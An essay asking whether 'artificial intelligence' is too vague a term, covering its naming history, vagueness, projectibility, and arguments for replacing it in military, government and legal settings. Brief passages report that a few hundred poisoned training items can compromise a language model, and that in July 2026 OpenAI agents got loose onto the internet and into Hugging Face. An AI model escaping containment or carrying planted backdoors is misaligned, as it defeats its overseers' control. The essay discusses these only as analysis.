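# Is "Artificial Intelligence" Too Vague a Term, and What Should Non-Human Intelligences Be Called?

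## What "artificial intelligence" covers, and the ways a term can be too loose

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the common name for machines, nearly always computer programs, that do things for which people need intelligence, and for the branch of research that builds them. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term in 1955. Engineers, journalists and salespeople have since applied it to chess programs, tax software, spam filters, speech recognition and large language models. Large language models are the programs behind today's chatbots, and they learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. People also use the term for machines that nobody has built, such as a superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain.

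Critics of the term make two opposing complaints. One is that it covers too much. Spell checkers are AI, or were when they were new, and so are large language models. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that language models can solve research-level problems in mathematics and still get trivial arithmetic wrong. Knowing about spell checkers would hardly help anyone predict what a language model will do. In *The Worldbuilder's Problem With AI*, a newsletter essay about inventing fictional futures, Kaelen draws a series of seemingly obvious distinctions between things the term covers. A spell checker is not a language model, a language model need not be capable of independent judgement, a system with judgement need not be aware of itself, and a self-aware intelligence may still not be a person.

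The other complaint is that the term covers too little. Anyone who worries about humans losing control to cleverer minds has some reason to worry about an uplifted animal (a non-human animal whose intelligence people have deliberately raised) or a hive mind (a mind made up of several individuals that are, or could be, minds themselves). Neither is AI as philosophers usually define it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* restricts the term to intelligence "made, not grown", which excludes animals, if they think, and human beings, however they are conceived. *Reason About Intelligence, Not AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that most of what people say about keeping a superintelligent AI's values in line with ours applies to any superintelligence, and that writers who think the artificial kind is special should have to show it topic by topic.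 The post allows that AI differs in some ways, such as being quicker to copy and probably easier to improve. Several commenters objected to its main example, that corporations and nation states are already superintelligences. One thought such bodies were much stupider than individual people in many ways that matter.

Intelligence itself has no agreed definition. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on where charitable effort should go, adopts one that is popular among writers about AI's future: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also gave it a mathematical form. Let π be an agent, meaning anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Its intelligence is then

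Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Success in simple environments therefore counts for more than success in any one intricate environment. The formula is exact, but nobody can score a real system with it, because no program can compute K in general.

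The formula doesn't depend on substrate, the physical stuff a mind runs on, such as neurons or computer chips. Neither does the broad notion of a mind as a system that holds some picture of its surroundings and uses it to work out what to do. Whether a mind must also be conscious is a separate dispute, and Hawley (2019) observes in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* that many definitions of intelligence leave consciousness out. The uplifted animal is therefore excluded because it isn't "artificial", whereas the spell checker is included because "intelligence" is broad enough to cover it.

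### How the field got its name

According to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, the Oxford English Dictionary gives *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) as the first recorded use of the term. In this grant application, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for support for ten men to work for two months in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves.

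Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop* lists cybernetics, automata theory and complex information processing as names then in use for work on thinking machines, and treats their number as a sign of varied outlooks. McCarthy knew the automata label from collecting papers with Shannon for *Automata Studies* (1956). Shannon wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that hinted at machine intelligence. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024), McCarthy was disappointed that most of the papers dealt with the theory of automata and only one or two with machine intelligence, his chief interest. He wanted the summer project's name to state its aim openly.

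The rival names would have given the field a different focus. "Automata studies" suggests a branch of mathematics about abstract machines that change state by fixed rules and what they can compute, with no implied connection to minds. "Complex information processing", the phrase that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon favoured, describes something that both a brain and a computer might do, so a program for proving theorems could also serve as a theory of how people prove them. Cybernetics, the field of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, dealt with control and communication in both animals and machines, and Hawley reports that McCarthy chose the new term partly to distinguish his own work from it. These last two names cover both living things and machines, which "artificial" separates. Had either caught on, the complaint about uplifted animals would have been much weaker. The complaint about spell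 checkers would have remained, since even a payroll system can process information in complex ways.

Nguyen attributes the proposal's lack of a definition of intelligence to its practical purpose, which was to get money. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, go further and treat the name itself as mainly branding, meant to appeal to funders and to distinguish the field from Wiener's work. The proposal's conjecture suggests another reason. If the features of intelligence had yet to be described precisely, and describing them was part of the summer's work, then a definition belonged at the end of the research. This is a reasonable way to begin a science, and chemists likewise worked on acids long before they could define them.

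Researchers never settled on a definition of intelligence. According to Nguyen, they instead replaced "intelligence" with particular abilities they could work with, such as reasoning or the use of language. Each school then judged progress by its own standard, and once machines mastered a task, it tended to stop counting as evidence of intelligence.

It is hard to say how much the name mattered. Some of the people at Dartmouth disliked it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. The *Preface to the Issue, "Artificial Intelligence"*, from the journal *Daedalus*, credits it with a great deal, because without the hint of a machine replicating human intelligence there would have been less incentive to build so large an enterprise. The name may have raised the money and the expectations, but the research was under way before the name existed. The Stanford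 Encyclopedia points to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, and Newell and Simon brought a working theorem prover to the workshop.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, breadth and the lack of a common nature

In the strict sense, a term is vague if it has borderline cases, where nothing settles whether it applies. "Bald" is the textbook example, since even an exact count of the hairs on a man's head may not settle whether he is bald. People who call "AI" vague often mean that it has a different fault, and different faults have different remedies.

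"AI" is vague in exactly this sense. Hawley, who trained as a computational astrophysicist, takes the case of fitting a line to a set of data points. Scientists did this for centuries without thinking of it as artificial intelligence. Yet the same exercise opens many courses in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by adjusting themselves to data instead of following rules that somebody wrote by hand. Dahlgren, in *AI is not AI is not AI*, offers a neighbouring case, logistic regression in a spreadsheet, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The method computes

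p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where x is a list of measurements, w a list of weights that the method learns, and b a constant. A single artificial neuron of the classic kind computes the same thing. Put a few hundred of these side by side, stack them in layers, go on adding, vary the design, and after a very long series of small changes the result is a language model. No step in the series is the one at which statistics turns into AI. Appleton, writing on a personal site, pushes the border further out still and argues that a modern refrigerator qualifies, since it pursues an objective and adjusts its behaviour to feedback from its surroundings.

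What counts as AI also changes over time. Hawley quotes a piece of folklore from the field, that a machine counts as AI when it does "what we used to think only a human could do". Speech recognition was considered AI when it worked badly, but now that it works well on every phone, many people regard it as a tool that is *just* pattern matching. According to Dahlgren, the same thing happened earlier to calculators and spell checkers, so the spell checker in the first complaint is a slightly dated example. Hawley also observes that while old successes drop out, old statistical techniques come in, because "AI" attracts more excitement than "statistics" does, so we can't count on the term to narrow on its own.

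A term can also be ambiguous, which means it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bank" does. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* lists two for "AI": behaviour characteristic of human minds when man-made machines exhibit it, and the area of research concerned with it. Linguists test for ambiguity by using a word once in two senses and checking whether the sentence sounds odd. "AI is seventy years old and crashed on Tuesday" sounds odd because "AI" has to mean both the research field and a machine. Bender (2026) identifies a more troublesome pair of meanings. "AI" can mean a system that does *something* that previously only people could do, or one that can do *anything* that people can do. A program that translates menus is AI in the first sense but not the second.

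An argument that switches between meanings like these from one step to the next commits an equivocation, and so it fails. Suppose someone reasons that a translation program is AI, that AI can do any desk job a person can do, and that a translation program can therefore do any desk job. Each premise is true on one of Bender's readings, but no single reading makes both true, so the premises don't support the conclusion. Few people would fall for this in three short lines, but it's much easier to miss in a long article where the meaning changes somewhere around the middle. The computer scientist Michael Jordan, whom Hawley quotes, had something like this in mind when he complained that public debate uses "AI" as "an intellectual wildcard".

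A broad term is easily confused with an ambiguous one, but it has a single meaning that covers very different things. "Animal" covers sponges and elephants in the same sense, and zoologists don't want to abolish it. "Some AI filters spam and some proves theorems" likewise uses "AI" in one sense to describe a varied set of programs. Broad terms do make it easy to overgeneralise. A reader who learns that one AI system made up legal citations might conclude that the AI in a hospital scanner will make up tumours. "AI" may mean the same thing throughout that reasoning. Even a careful definition would not prevent the mistake, because both systems would satisfy it.

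The things the term covers may still have no common nature. The standard example in philosophy is jade, a name jewellers use for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike and suit the same carvings but differ in chemical composition and crystal structure. With artifacts the doubt is more general. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a long tradition that denies artifacts form real kinds, and cites the philosopher Hilary Kornblith for the view that two artifacts belong together, at least for the most part, because they perform the same function. Even this view has its puzzles, such as whether a folded chair, which nobody can sit on, is still a chair. The paper also covers a more hopeful view, that clocks, engines and tractors do have a unifying principle in the engineering that makes their parts achieve a function together, much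 as an animal's organs keep it alive.

"AI" is a loose term on either account. Spelling a word, steering a car and proving a theorem are different functions. The working principles also differ. Tax software of the kind Hawley describes follows a tree of questions that programmers wrote in advance, whereas a language model contains no such tree.

### Three indeterminacies, and why none entails another

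Luccioni, an AI researcher, and LaCroix, a philosopher, make the political argument that loose talk of "AI" serves the companies that sell it. As part of that argument, they distinguish three ways in which the term is indeterminate.

*Referential indeterminacy* means that a term doesn't consistently refer to a single, well-defined class of objects. One speaker uses "AI" for a computational method, another for a particular model, an application, the data centres and power lines behind it, or a future machine, and the same speaker may switch between these without noticing. Protests against AI are an example. Vandals at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls, and marchers elsewhere have carried pictures of killer robots, pictures of surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots consume. It isn't clear that all these opponents of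 AI oppose the same thing.

*Conceptual indeterminacy* means that no one has found agreed conditions that every AI system meets and nothing else does. Requiring learning would exclude Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov using knowledge programmers had put in by hand. Requiring only that a system perform a task that takes people some thought would include pocket calculators. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "intelligence", for which Nguyen cites a collection of some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Nguyen doubts that more effort would reduce them to one, and suggests treating intelligence as a set of features that each come in degrees, including learning, planning, abstraction and the efficient use of resources.

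That would explain some famous disagreements. Researchers who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 saw it as an early version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun considered language models less intelligent than a house cat. Nguyen thinks the testers were judging breadth of performance and LeCun was judging reasoning, and that separate words for these features would have made the disagreement more precise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues instead that the two sides largely agreed about what GPT-4 did but disagreed about whether it counted as intelligence. The paper likens "intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie described as a contested concept, one that carries praise, has many parts, and has rival users who know that others use it differently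 and turn that to their advantage. If this is right, new words will help less than Nguyen hopes, because each side will still want to use the prestigious one.

*Ontological indeterminacy* is the jade problem. "Artificial intelligence" may not refer to a single kind of technology, only to a collection of techniques and products grouped under one name for historical, institutional and commercial reasons.

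Luccioni and LaCroix hold that these three conditions reinforce one another but that none logically entails the others. They briefly reason that the criteria for belonging to a category are separate from whether a real kind exists behind it. Three examples support the claim more firmly, because each shows one indeterminacy without the other two. Cholera shows only referential indeterminacy. Doctors agree on what it is, and a single species of bacterium causes it, but "the fight against cholera" may refer to killing the bacterium, rehydrating a patient or digging sewers, and a speaker can drift from one to another. Water, before chemists had analysed it, shows only conceptual indeterminacy. Nobody could have given a correct and generally accepted account of what makes something water, but people pointed to the same stuff in wells and rivers, and the stuff was of one kind. In the third example,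 the class of objects weighing under 3 kg, the criterion and the membership are exact, but the members have no nature in common.

These kinds of looseness need different remedies. If it is unclear what a speaker is referring to, the speaker can name the model or the data centre. If people lack agreed criteria for the term, stipulating a definition helps up to a point, and Bender recommends a working definition for the purpose at hand because discussions without one risk incoherence. But a definition can't give things a common nature, so a lawyer could define "AI system" with perfect clarity and still end up with a class whose members have as little in common as objects under 3 kg.

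### Projectibility

The most useful test of whether a category is good comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A category is *projectible* if its members are enough alike that findings about some can be expected to hold for the rest. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that other pieces do too. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that the other men there are third sons, even though "men in this room" is a clear enough category.

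The usual explanation for the difference is that pieces of copper share an atomic structure that causes their behaviour. Each atom has an outer electron that comes loose easily, so the metal carries a current. The men in the room share a location, which has no effect on their birth order.

Goodman was not satisfied with explanations like this, and devised a puzzle to show that you can't tell from a word's clarity or logical form whether it is projectible. His invented word "grue" applies to things that people examine before a certain future date and find to be green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman's answer was that people have successfully projected "green" many times, and nobody has projected "grue". On that view, whether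 "AI" is projectible depends on its record as a basis for prediction, not on its seventy years of popularity.

Projectibility is therefore independent of vagueness. "Bald" has no sharp border, yet a person who learns that a few bald men burn their scalps in the sun can confidently expect the same of others. "Alive" is even vaguer, with viruses as the standard borderline case, but it is among the most projectible words in science. Biologists who found that some organisms store their genes in DNA had excellent reason to expect the same of organisms they had never examined. An exact term can support few predictions. A kitchen scale will settle whether something weighs under 3 kg, but a person who finds that a teacup in that class is brittle has learned nothing about a kitten that is also in it. The class does help predict postage. A category projects some properties and not others, so whether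 it is a good one depends on which properties a person needs to predict.

By this standard, "AI" is vague, but that is not a serious objection to the term. The serious objection, which Luccioni and LaCroix raise almost in passing, is that claims about one AI system "cannot necessarily be generalised to another". How far this holds depends on the property. Nearly all AI systems are software, so someone who finds that one can be copied perfectly in minutes can reasonably expect the same of the others. It is harder to generalise about how systems fail. Hawley contrasts older programs built on handwritten rules, which tended to break down completely when a case fell slightly outside the rules, with machine-learning systems, whose performance tends to decline gradually as their data get worse. An engineer who studied a dozen AI systems in 1985 and correctly found them brittle would have been wrong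 to conclude that AI in general is brittle, because many later systems were not.

Narrower categories support generalizations better, though not as well as copper does. Nguyen lists regularities that hold across deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks. Performance tends to improve with more computing power, networks lose old skills when retrained on new data, and language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. Nguyen adds that such findings typically hold only in closely related settings, unlike gravity, which is the same for a falling stone as for the Moon.

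Generalising from "AI" to "intelligence" or "mind" carries a risk that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim pointed out in 1992. Jade is two different minerals, so tests on jadeite alone don't support conclusions about all jade. Kim argued that words for mental states may have the same problem. If pain comes from different mechanisms in humans and reptiles, findings about pain in one may not apply to the other. Jerry Fodor replied in 1997 that many generalisations in sciences such as psychology hold across very different mechanisms. Eyes suggest how Kim and Fodor could both be partly right. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, but both need a lens to focus light into a sharp image because the same optics apply. Only the human eye has a blind spot, because its optic nerve passes through the retina, while the octopus's nerve fibres run behind it. Similarly, a finding about intelligence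 that follows from what pursuing goals requires should carry over from neurons to chips, but one that follows from how brains happened to evolve, or how engineers happen to train networks, may not.

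## The argument for dropping the term, and the replies

In 2022 the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law, a research and advocacy group, announced that it would no longer use "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "machine learning" in its work. Emily Tucker, then the center's executive director, explained the decision in an essay, *Artifice and Intelligence*. Instead of using those terms, staff would describe as specifically as they could what a technology is and how it works, name the companies behind it, and attribute actions to the people who build and use it, never to the technology.

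Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) cite Tucker in *Stop Saying "AI"*, which makes the case at much greater length. They want researchers, developers and policymakers to cut "AI" from their debates as far as possible and to name particular kinds of system instead. The argument has four premises:

1. The systems that people call AI differ in how they work and in what harm they can do.
2. What is true of one is often false of another.
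3. The shared word invites people to carry claims across anyway.
4. More specific words are available.

If all four hold, people should use the more specific words in debate. Hardly anyone denies that the systems differ. People disagree about how much the term misleads and whether the substitutes are better.

### Document search, target lists and drone swarms

Wood and colleagues survey military systems because even this one field is highly varied. Among the most mundane is GAMECHANGER, which the US Department of Defense developed to search its own policies, reportedly more than 100 times as long as *War and Peace* in total. GAMECHANGER uses a language model to find the documents relevant to a task and to point out gaps, duplications and conflicts. Language models can be dangerous in this work if they make small changes to the wording. A legal term may have a body of case law behind it, so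 replacing it with an everyday synonym could lead an officer to break the law. Wood and colleagues think GAMECHANGER mostly avoids this danger because it retrieves documents and writes little text of its own.

Lavender is a database of people that the Israel Defense Forces use, known to outsiders mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. It gives each person a risk score based on data such as phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and puts the people with the highest scores forward for possible lethal attack. A mistake can kill someone who simply moves house often. Wood and colleagues also worry that officers will let the system decide who might die when they ought to decide themselves. Even when a human has the final say, the way a screen presents a recommendation may incline them to accept it.

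A central question about a swarm of armed drones is what each drone does when it loses contact with the others, a question that doesn't arise for document search tools. Developers may train the drones by reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error over millions of simulated runs. The drones can then arrive at joint manoeuvres that no human commander would think of or even understand, which makes it hard to supervise them during an attack and to correct them afterwards.

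Systems with similar jobs can also fail in different ways. Clearview AI's face recognition and Primer's analysis of intercepted Russian speech both help analysts to process intelligence. The familiar worry about face recognition is that it makes more errors for some ethnic groups. A speech system trained on too little of a dialect may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Programs that predict when aircraft need maintenance have a different problem. They learn mainly from aircraft that survived, because the data from the worst failures was often lost with the aircraft.

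These examples support the claim that what is true of one AI system is often false of another, but the technology accounts for only part of the difference. Wood and colleagues concede in a footnote that a system for analysing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make exactly the same mistakes, with the same level of inaccuracy. A mistake by the first leads to a bad report, while the same mistake by the second leads to a bad air strike. "Machine-learning classifier" would be a more specific name for both than "AI", but it would still leave out what matters most, the job each system does, so a speaker has to name that as well as the technology.

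Some findings apply to more than one kind of AI. People tend to trust automated advice too much, whether it concerns troop movements or targets. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data could compromise a language model, and they treat this as a risk for virtually all language models, including the ones that help soldiers with their email. They therefore go too far when they conclude in their introduction that "at no point" should anyone discuss or regulate AI as such, especially since they needed the phrase "military AI" to explain what they were surveying.

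### Loose terms in research on government

The worry is more than theoretical if experts routinely apply claims about one kind of AI to another. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, looked for this mistake in research on how governments use AI. They first sorted AI systems into five types, separating two systems only where the difference matters to a public value such as transparency, non-discrimination or accountability. A model gets its own type if officials can no longer inspect how it works, but not if it is merely more accurate.

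| Type | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Programmers write the rules | Florida's ACCESS platform, which checks eligibility for benefits |
| Glass-box | The system learns its rules from data, and experts can inspect them | A county in Pennsylvania's score for the risk of child abuse or neglect |
| Black-box | The system learns its rules from data, and even experts can't usefully inspect them | Amazon's abandoned program for screening CVs |
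| General-purpose | Developers train a model broadly, and others adapt it to particular jobs | New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Agentic | The system pursues goals through a series of actions | Estonia's planned upgrade of its Bürokratt assistant |

The types are meant to be projectible, so that someone who learns how accountability works for one black-box system can expect much the same of the next.

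Rystrøm and colleagues then collected the most-cited papers on the subject from 2019 to 2025, excluded those that used AI only as a research tool or weren't mainly about it, and read the remaining 91. In 50 of them (55%), a reader can't tell which type of system was studied. In 31%, the introduction discusses one type of system but the study examines another, and the difference matters to the argument. In 41%, at least one conclusion is broader than the evidence allows. These rates did not change significantly over the period.

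The most common problem was the use of broad terms, such as "AI", "algorithmic decision-making" or "chatbot", for specific systems. Researchers also applied findings about black-box systems to all other systems. In 2019, Wirtz and colleagues presented opacity and biased training data as problems of AI in general, although their own table of applications included rule-based systems, which have no training data. Other papers say that agencies need large amounts of good data to train AI, but an agency that buys access to a language model does not. Many general claims about AI also don't hold for agents. An official can check a chatbot's answers one at a time, but has no similar opportunity to check an agent that takes many steps across several government databases. None of the 91 papers studied an agent of this kind.

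It is less clear that the word caused the mistakes. Papers that discussed AI generically tended to overgeneralise more, but so did papers that had clearly studied a black-box system, and those researchers knew exactly what they were studying. Carelessness may also lead researchers both to use vague words and to draw overly broad conclusions. Experiments that change only the wording are a better test.

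The percentages are also somewhat uncertain. A second reader checked the passages the first had marked as mistakes and removed 20 of the 148 marks, but could not add any. Rystrøm and colleagues call their figures conservative because nobody looked for mistakes the first reader had missed. But the second reader knew the first one's verdict, and no two people coded enough papers independently to show how often they would agree. Highly cited papers also include many reviews and conceptual pieces, which probably make broader claims than case studies do. Even if the true rate of overgeneralising were half of 41%, it would be high for some of the field's most influential papers.

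### Many technologies, one culprit

Luccioni and LaCroix go further, arguing that the term is vague and also makes many technologies seem like one agent with tendencies of its own. A single noun suggests a single thing, and companies describe that thing as autonomous. Critics who then attack "AI" reinforce this impression, while the people who designed, sold and installed the systems are overlooked.

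Luccioni and LaCroix call the public reaction a *moral panic*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for an episode in which the press, politicians and experts inflate a fairly minor incident into a threat to society's values. In Cohen's cases, respectable people raise the alarm about a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that much of the alarm about AI comes from the heads of the companies that make it, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore worth investing in.

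Luccioni and LaCroix give the example of technology executives who defend the energy use of new data centres by promising that AI will help to solve climate change. They say the programs that have proved most useful for climate modelling, materials science and monitoring wildlife are mostly small predictive ones, whereas the new data centres mainly serve large language models. Because both are called "AI", the small programs' achievements can be credited to the large models. Language models may yet make such contributions themselves, but the case for building the data centres should then rest on those results.

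The other example is weaker. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI had developed got onto the internet and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like quirks of the software. They may be right, but the term "AI" isn't the cause. Someone who writes "OpenAI's agents went rogue" identifies the system specifically and still blames the agents. People also blame "the market", and a narrower name for it wouldn't stop them. The Georgetown rule of attributing actions to people addresses this problem directly, and anyone can follow it while still saying "AI".

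A warning can help sales and also be true, so pointing out who profits from fear of AI doesn't show that the public is panicking. To show that the fear exceeds the danger, somebody has to examine what the systems can do and how well their makers control them. In a case like the one at Hugging Face, a company may have failed to contain its software, and the software may also have behaved in ways nobody wanted.

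### Whether laws about AI must fail

Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that if "AI" doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern it will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". This doesn't follow, because lawmakers can use a loose label to mark out a field and then set different rules for different things within it. Food law works even though it covers honey, oysters and chewing gum, which hardly form a unified class.

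The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, started with a very wide definition of AI. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) complained that the first draft took in any software that used machine learning or logic-based procedures, and an annex to the draft also listed statistical approaches and search methods. The final Act defines an AI system, roughly, as software that can work with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, a piece of text or a decision. The drafters chose "infers" to leave out software that only carries out rules people have written.

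The European Commission has since tried to clarify which systems count as AI. It issued draft guidelines in February 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025) reported, and a final version that July. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a spam filter that learns from labelled emails is an AI system, and so is an early expert system for medical diagnosis that reasons from knowledge supplied by doctors. The Commission excludes a chess program that judges positions with a handwritten formula and chooses moves using minimax, a search method that assumes the opponent will always pick the best reply. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, worked in much this way, so it would apparently not count as AI. Yet the Commission lists search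 methods among the techniques of AI a few pages earlier.

Logistic regression, an old method on the border between statistics and AI, is also hard to classify here. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", with logistic regression as an example, and suggests that many years of use may be a sign that a system does only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) replied in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), published the day after the draft, that the age of a method should be irrelevant. It also read the exclusion narrowly, holding that a regression that helps decide who receives public benefits is still an AI system under the Act. The final guidelines keep the remark about age, so an agency with an old regression model has some excuse for thinking that the model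 is not an AI system, although a person wrongly refused benefits loses the same money either way.

The border also matters for the Act's newer rules. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that from 2 August 2026 chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI. A help-desk program that follows a fixed script would seem to be exempt because people wrote all its rules, though a customer may not be able to tell it from an AI chatbot.

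These defects are real, but they don't amount to failure, because the Act's duties depend much more on what people do with a system than on whether it is AI. The Commission writes that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. A spam filter, for example, qualifies as AI but faces no further requirements. The Act forbids certain practices, such as manipulating people and some kinds of social scoring, and it sets special requirements for high-risk uses, which legislators have postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

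Schuett (2019) argued for making this explicit in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. In a version that covers the 2021 draft of the Act, Schuett calls the draft's use of "AI" an "empty shell", because the lists of techniques and high-risk applications determine what the law covers. The paper sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It must not cover too much or too little, and it must be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the flexibility requirement. They cover harmless game-playing programs, and a definition that requires success at achieving goals excludes a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians.

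Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and define the law's scope by what causes it. The cause may be a technical approach, such as reinforcement learning, an application, such as face recognition, or a capability, such as making decisions without a human. For example, a virtual assistant calls for consumer protection if it can buy things, but not if it only remembers birthdays. By Schuett's own scoring, none of these elements is enough by itself. A law covering every system that can move physical objects, for instance, would apply to vending machines as well as industrial robots. Schuett therefore recommends combining the elements, as in a rule for police face recognition systems built with supervised learning, which means training on examples labeled with the right answers.

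Luccioni and LaCroix reach a similar conclusion. They acknowledge that some laws do better than others, such as a British law against models that generate child sexual abuse material and a Colorado law against discrimination in hiring, and they note that these laws target particular applications. So laws about AI need not fail if legislators write them for specific applications.

Colorado has since removed "AI" from the main category in its law. In May 2026 the state replaced its AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" AI systems, with a narrower law on "automated decision making technology". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law is due to take effect in January 2027 and covers tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. The motive was fear of overregulation, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing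 and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains, and not dislike of the word. The new term has borderline cases too. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes something, such as a score or a ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* reports that legislators excluded calculators, databases, firewalls and some spreadsheets by name. Critics of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never passed, also objected to a narrower term, "high-impact systems", because the bill left it for later regulations to define.

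A threshold of computing power is much more exact. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set reporting requirements for models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Luccioni and LaCroix describe the order as outdated almost as soon as it was enacted, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even an exact threshold can be a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, and because the amount of computing doesn't indicate what people will use a model for.

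Rules that depend on use also leave a gap, because some models have no particular use. The Commission's original proposal sorted systems by risk, and the EU's legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the resulting law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Companies that provide the most advanced models must now address risks including cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, whatever their customers do with the models.

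### Whether the substitutes are better

Anyone who wants to drop "AI" also needs a replacement. Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, proposed "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. The name makes it sound absurd to ask whether such systems will take over the world. Luccioni and LaCroix object that it makes the research sound more systematic than it need be. A bigger problem is that SALAMI covers roughly the same systems as "AI", including both spam filters and drones. The new name doesn't suggest a mind, but it gives us no better reason to expect that what is true of a spam filter is also true of a drone.

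Narrower terms do better in that respect, but fewer people know them. The software developer Simon Willison had spent a year writing "large language models" and explaining the phrase at the top of every article. In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) concluded that "AI" was good enough and that people already understood it. The abbreviation "LLM" was obscure, and once the programs could handle images as well as text, some writers had begun to say "LMM", for large multimodal model.

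The post annoyed people because Willison had also written that objections to the name were not a helpful contribution. Two days later he apologised in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that there were many good arguments against the term and that he had felt uncomfortable with it himself. He had chosen to spend his time explaining what the systems can do instead of persuading people to rename them, but he said this was a personal choice and he had been wrong to imply that others should make it too.

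The restated view is easier to accept, and it still has some force against Wood and colleagues. Each unfamiliar word makes it harder for a writer to reach the public, though "language model" is probably less of an obstacle than it was in early 2024. Unfamiliar words are only a small obstacle for military lawyers and researchers. Rystrøm and colleagues offer four questions for placing a system in one of their five types, and say that researchers can usually answer them from public information.

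People may also recognise a word without agreeing on what it means. One of Willison's readers pointed out that "AI" means one thing to researchers and another to people who know only ChatGPT. Another, Glyph Lefkowitz, argued that marketers and executives use the label *because* the public confuses it with science fiction. Willison's remedy was to keep "AI" and tell people that ChatGPT is "not AGI". He thought this was beyond dispute, but some researchers had called GPT-4 an early version of AGI the year before.

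Specific terms can change their meaning too. Ten years ago a chatbot was usually a program that followed a handwritten tree of questions and answers. Now it may be a general-purpose model that can also take actions on a user's behalf. Rystrøm and colleagues criticise a 2020 experiment by Aoki on public trust in government chatbots because it doesn't establish which kind of chatbot it concerns. A reader in 2026 could easily apply its results to systems that work completely differently. "Chatbot" describes what the user sees, which has hardly changed, so the word stayed the same when the underlying technology changed. A term for how a system works would have been better here, although the splintering of "LLM" suggests that such terms don't keep their meanings for long either.

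General-purpose models make it harder to draw lines between types of AI. Wood and colleagues separate document search from office work, yet Germany's armed forces use a tool, iFinder, that combines document search with a chatbot, and the US platform Ask Sage helps with coding, purchasing, legal compliance and data analysis. Schuett foresaw the same difficulty with AGI, where listing applications is of little use because the systems are defined by their generality. Even the five types for public administration have unclear boundaries. Rystrøm and colleagues treat agentic systems as a subset of general-purpose ones but give self-driving cars as an example, and a model trained only to drive isn't general-purpose.

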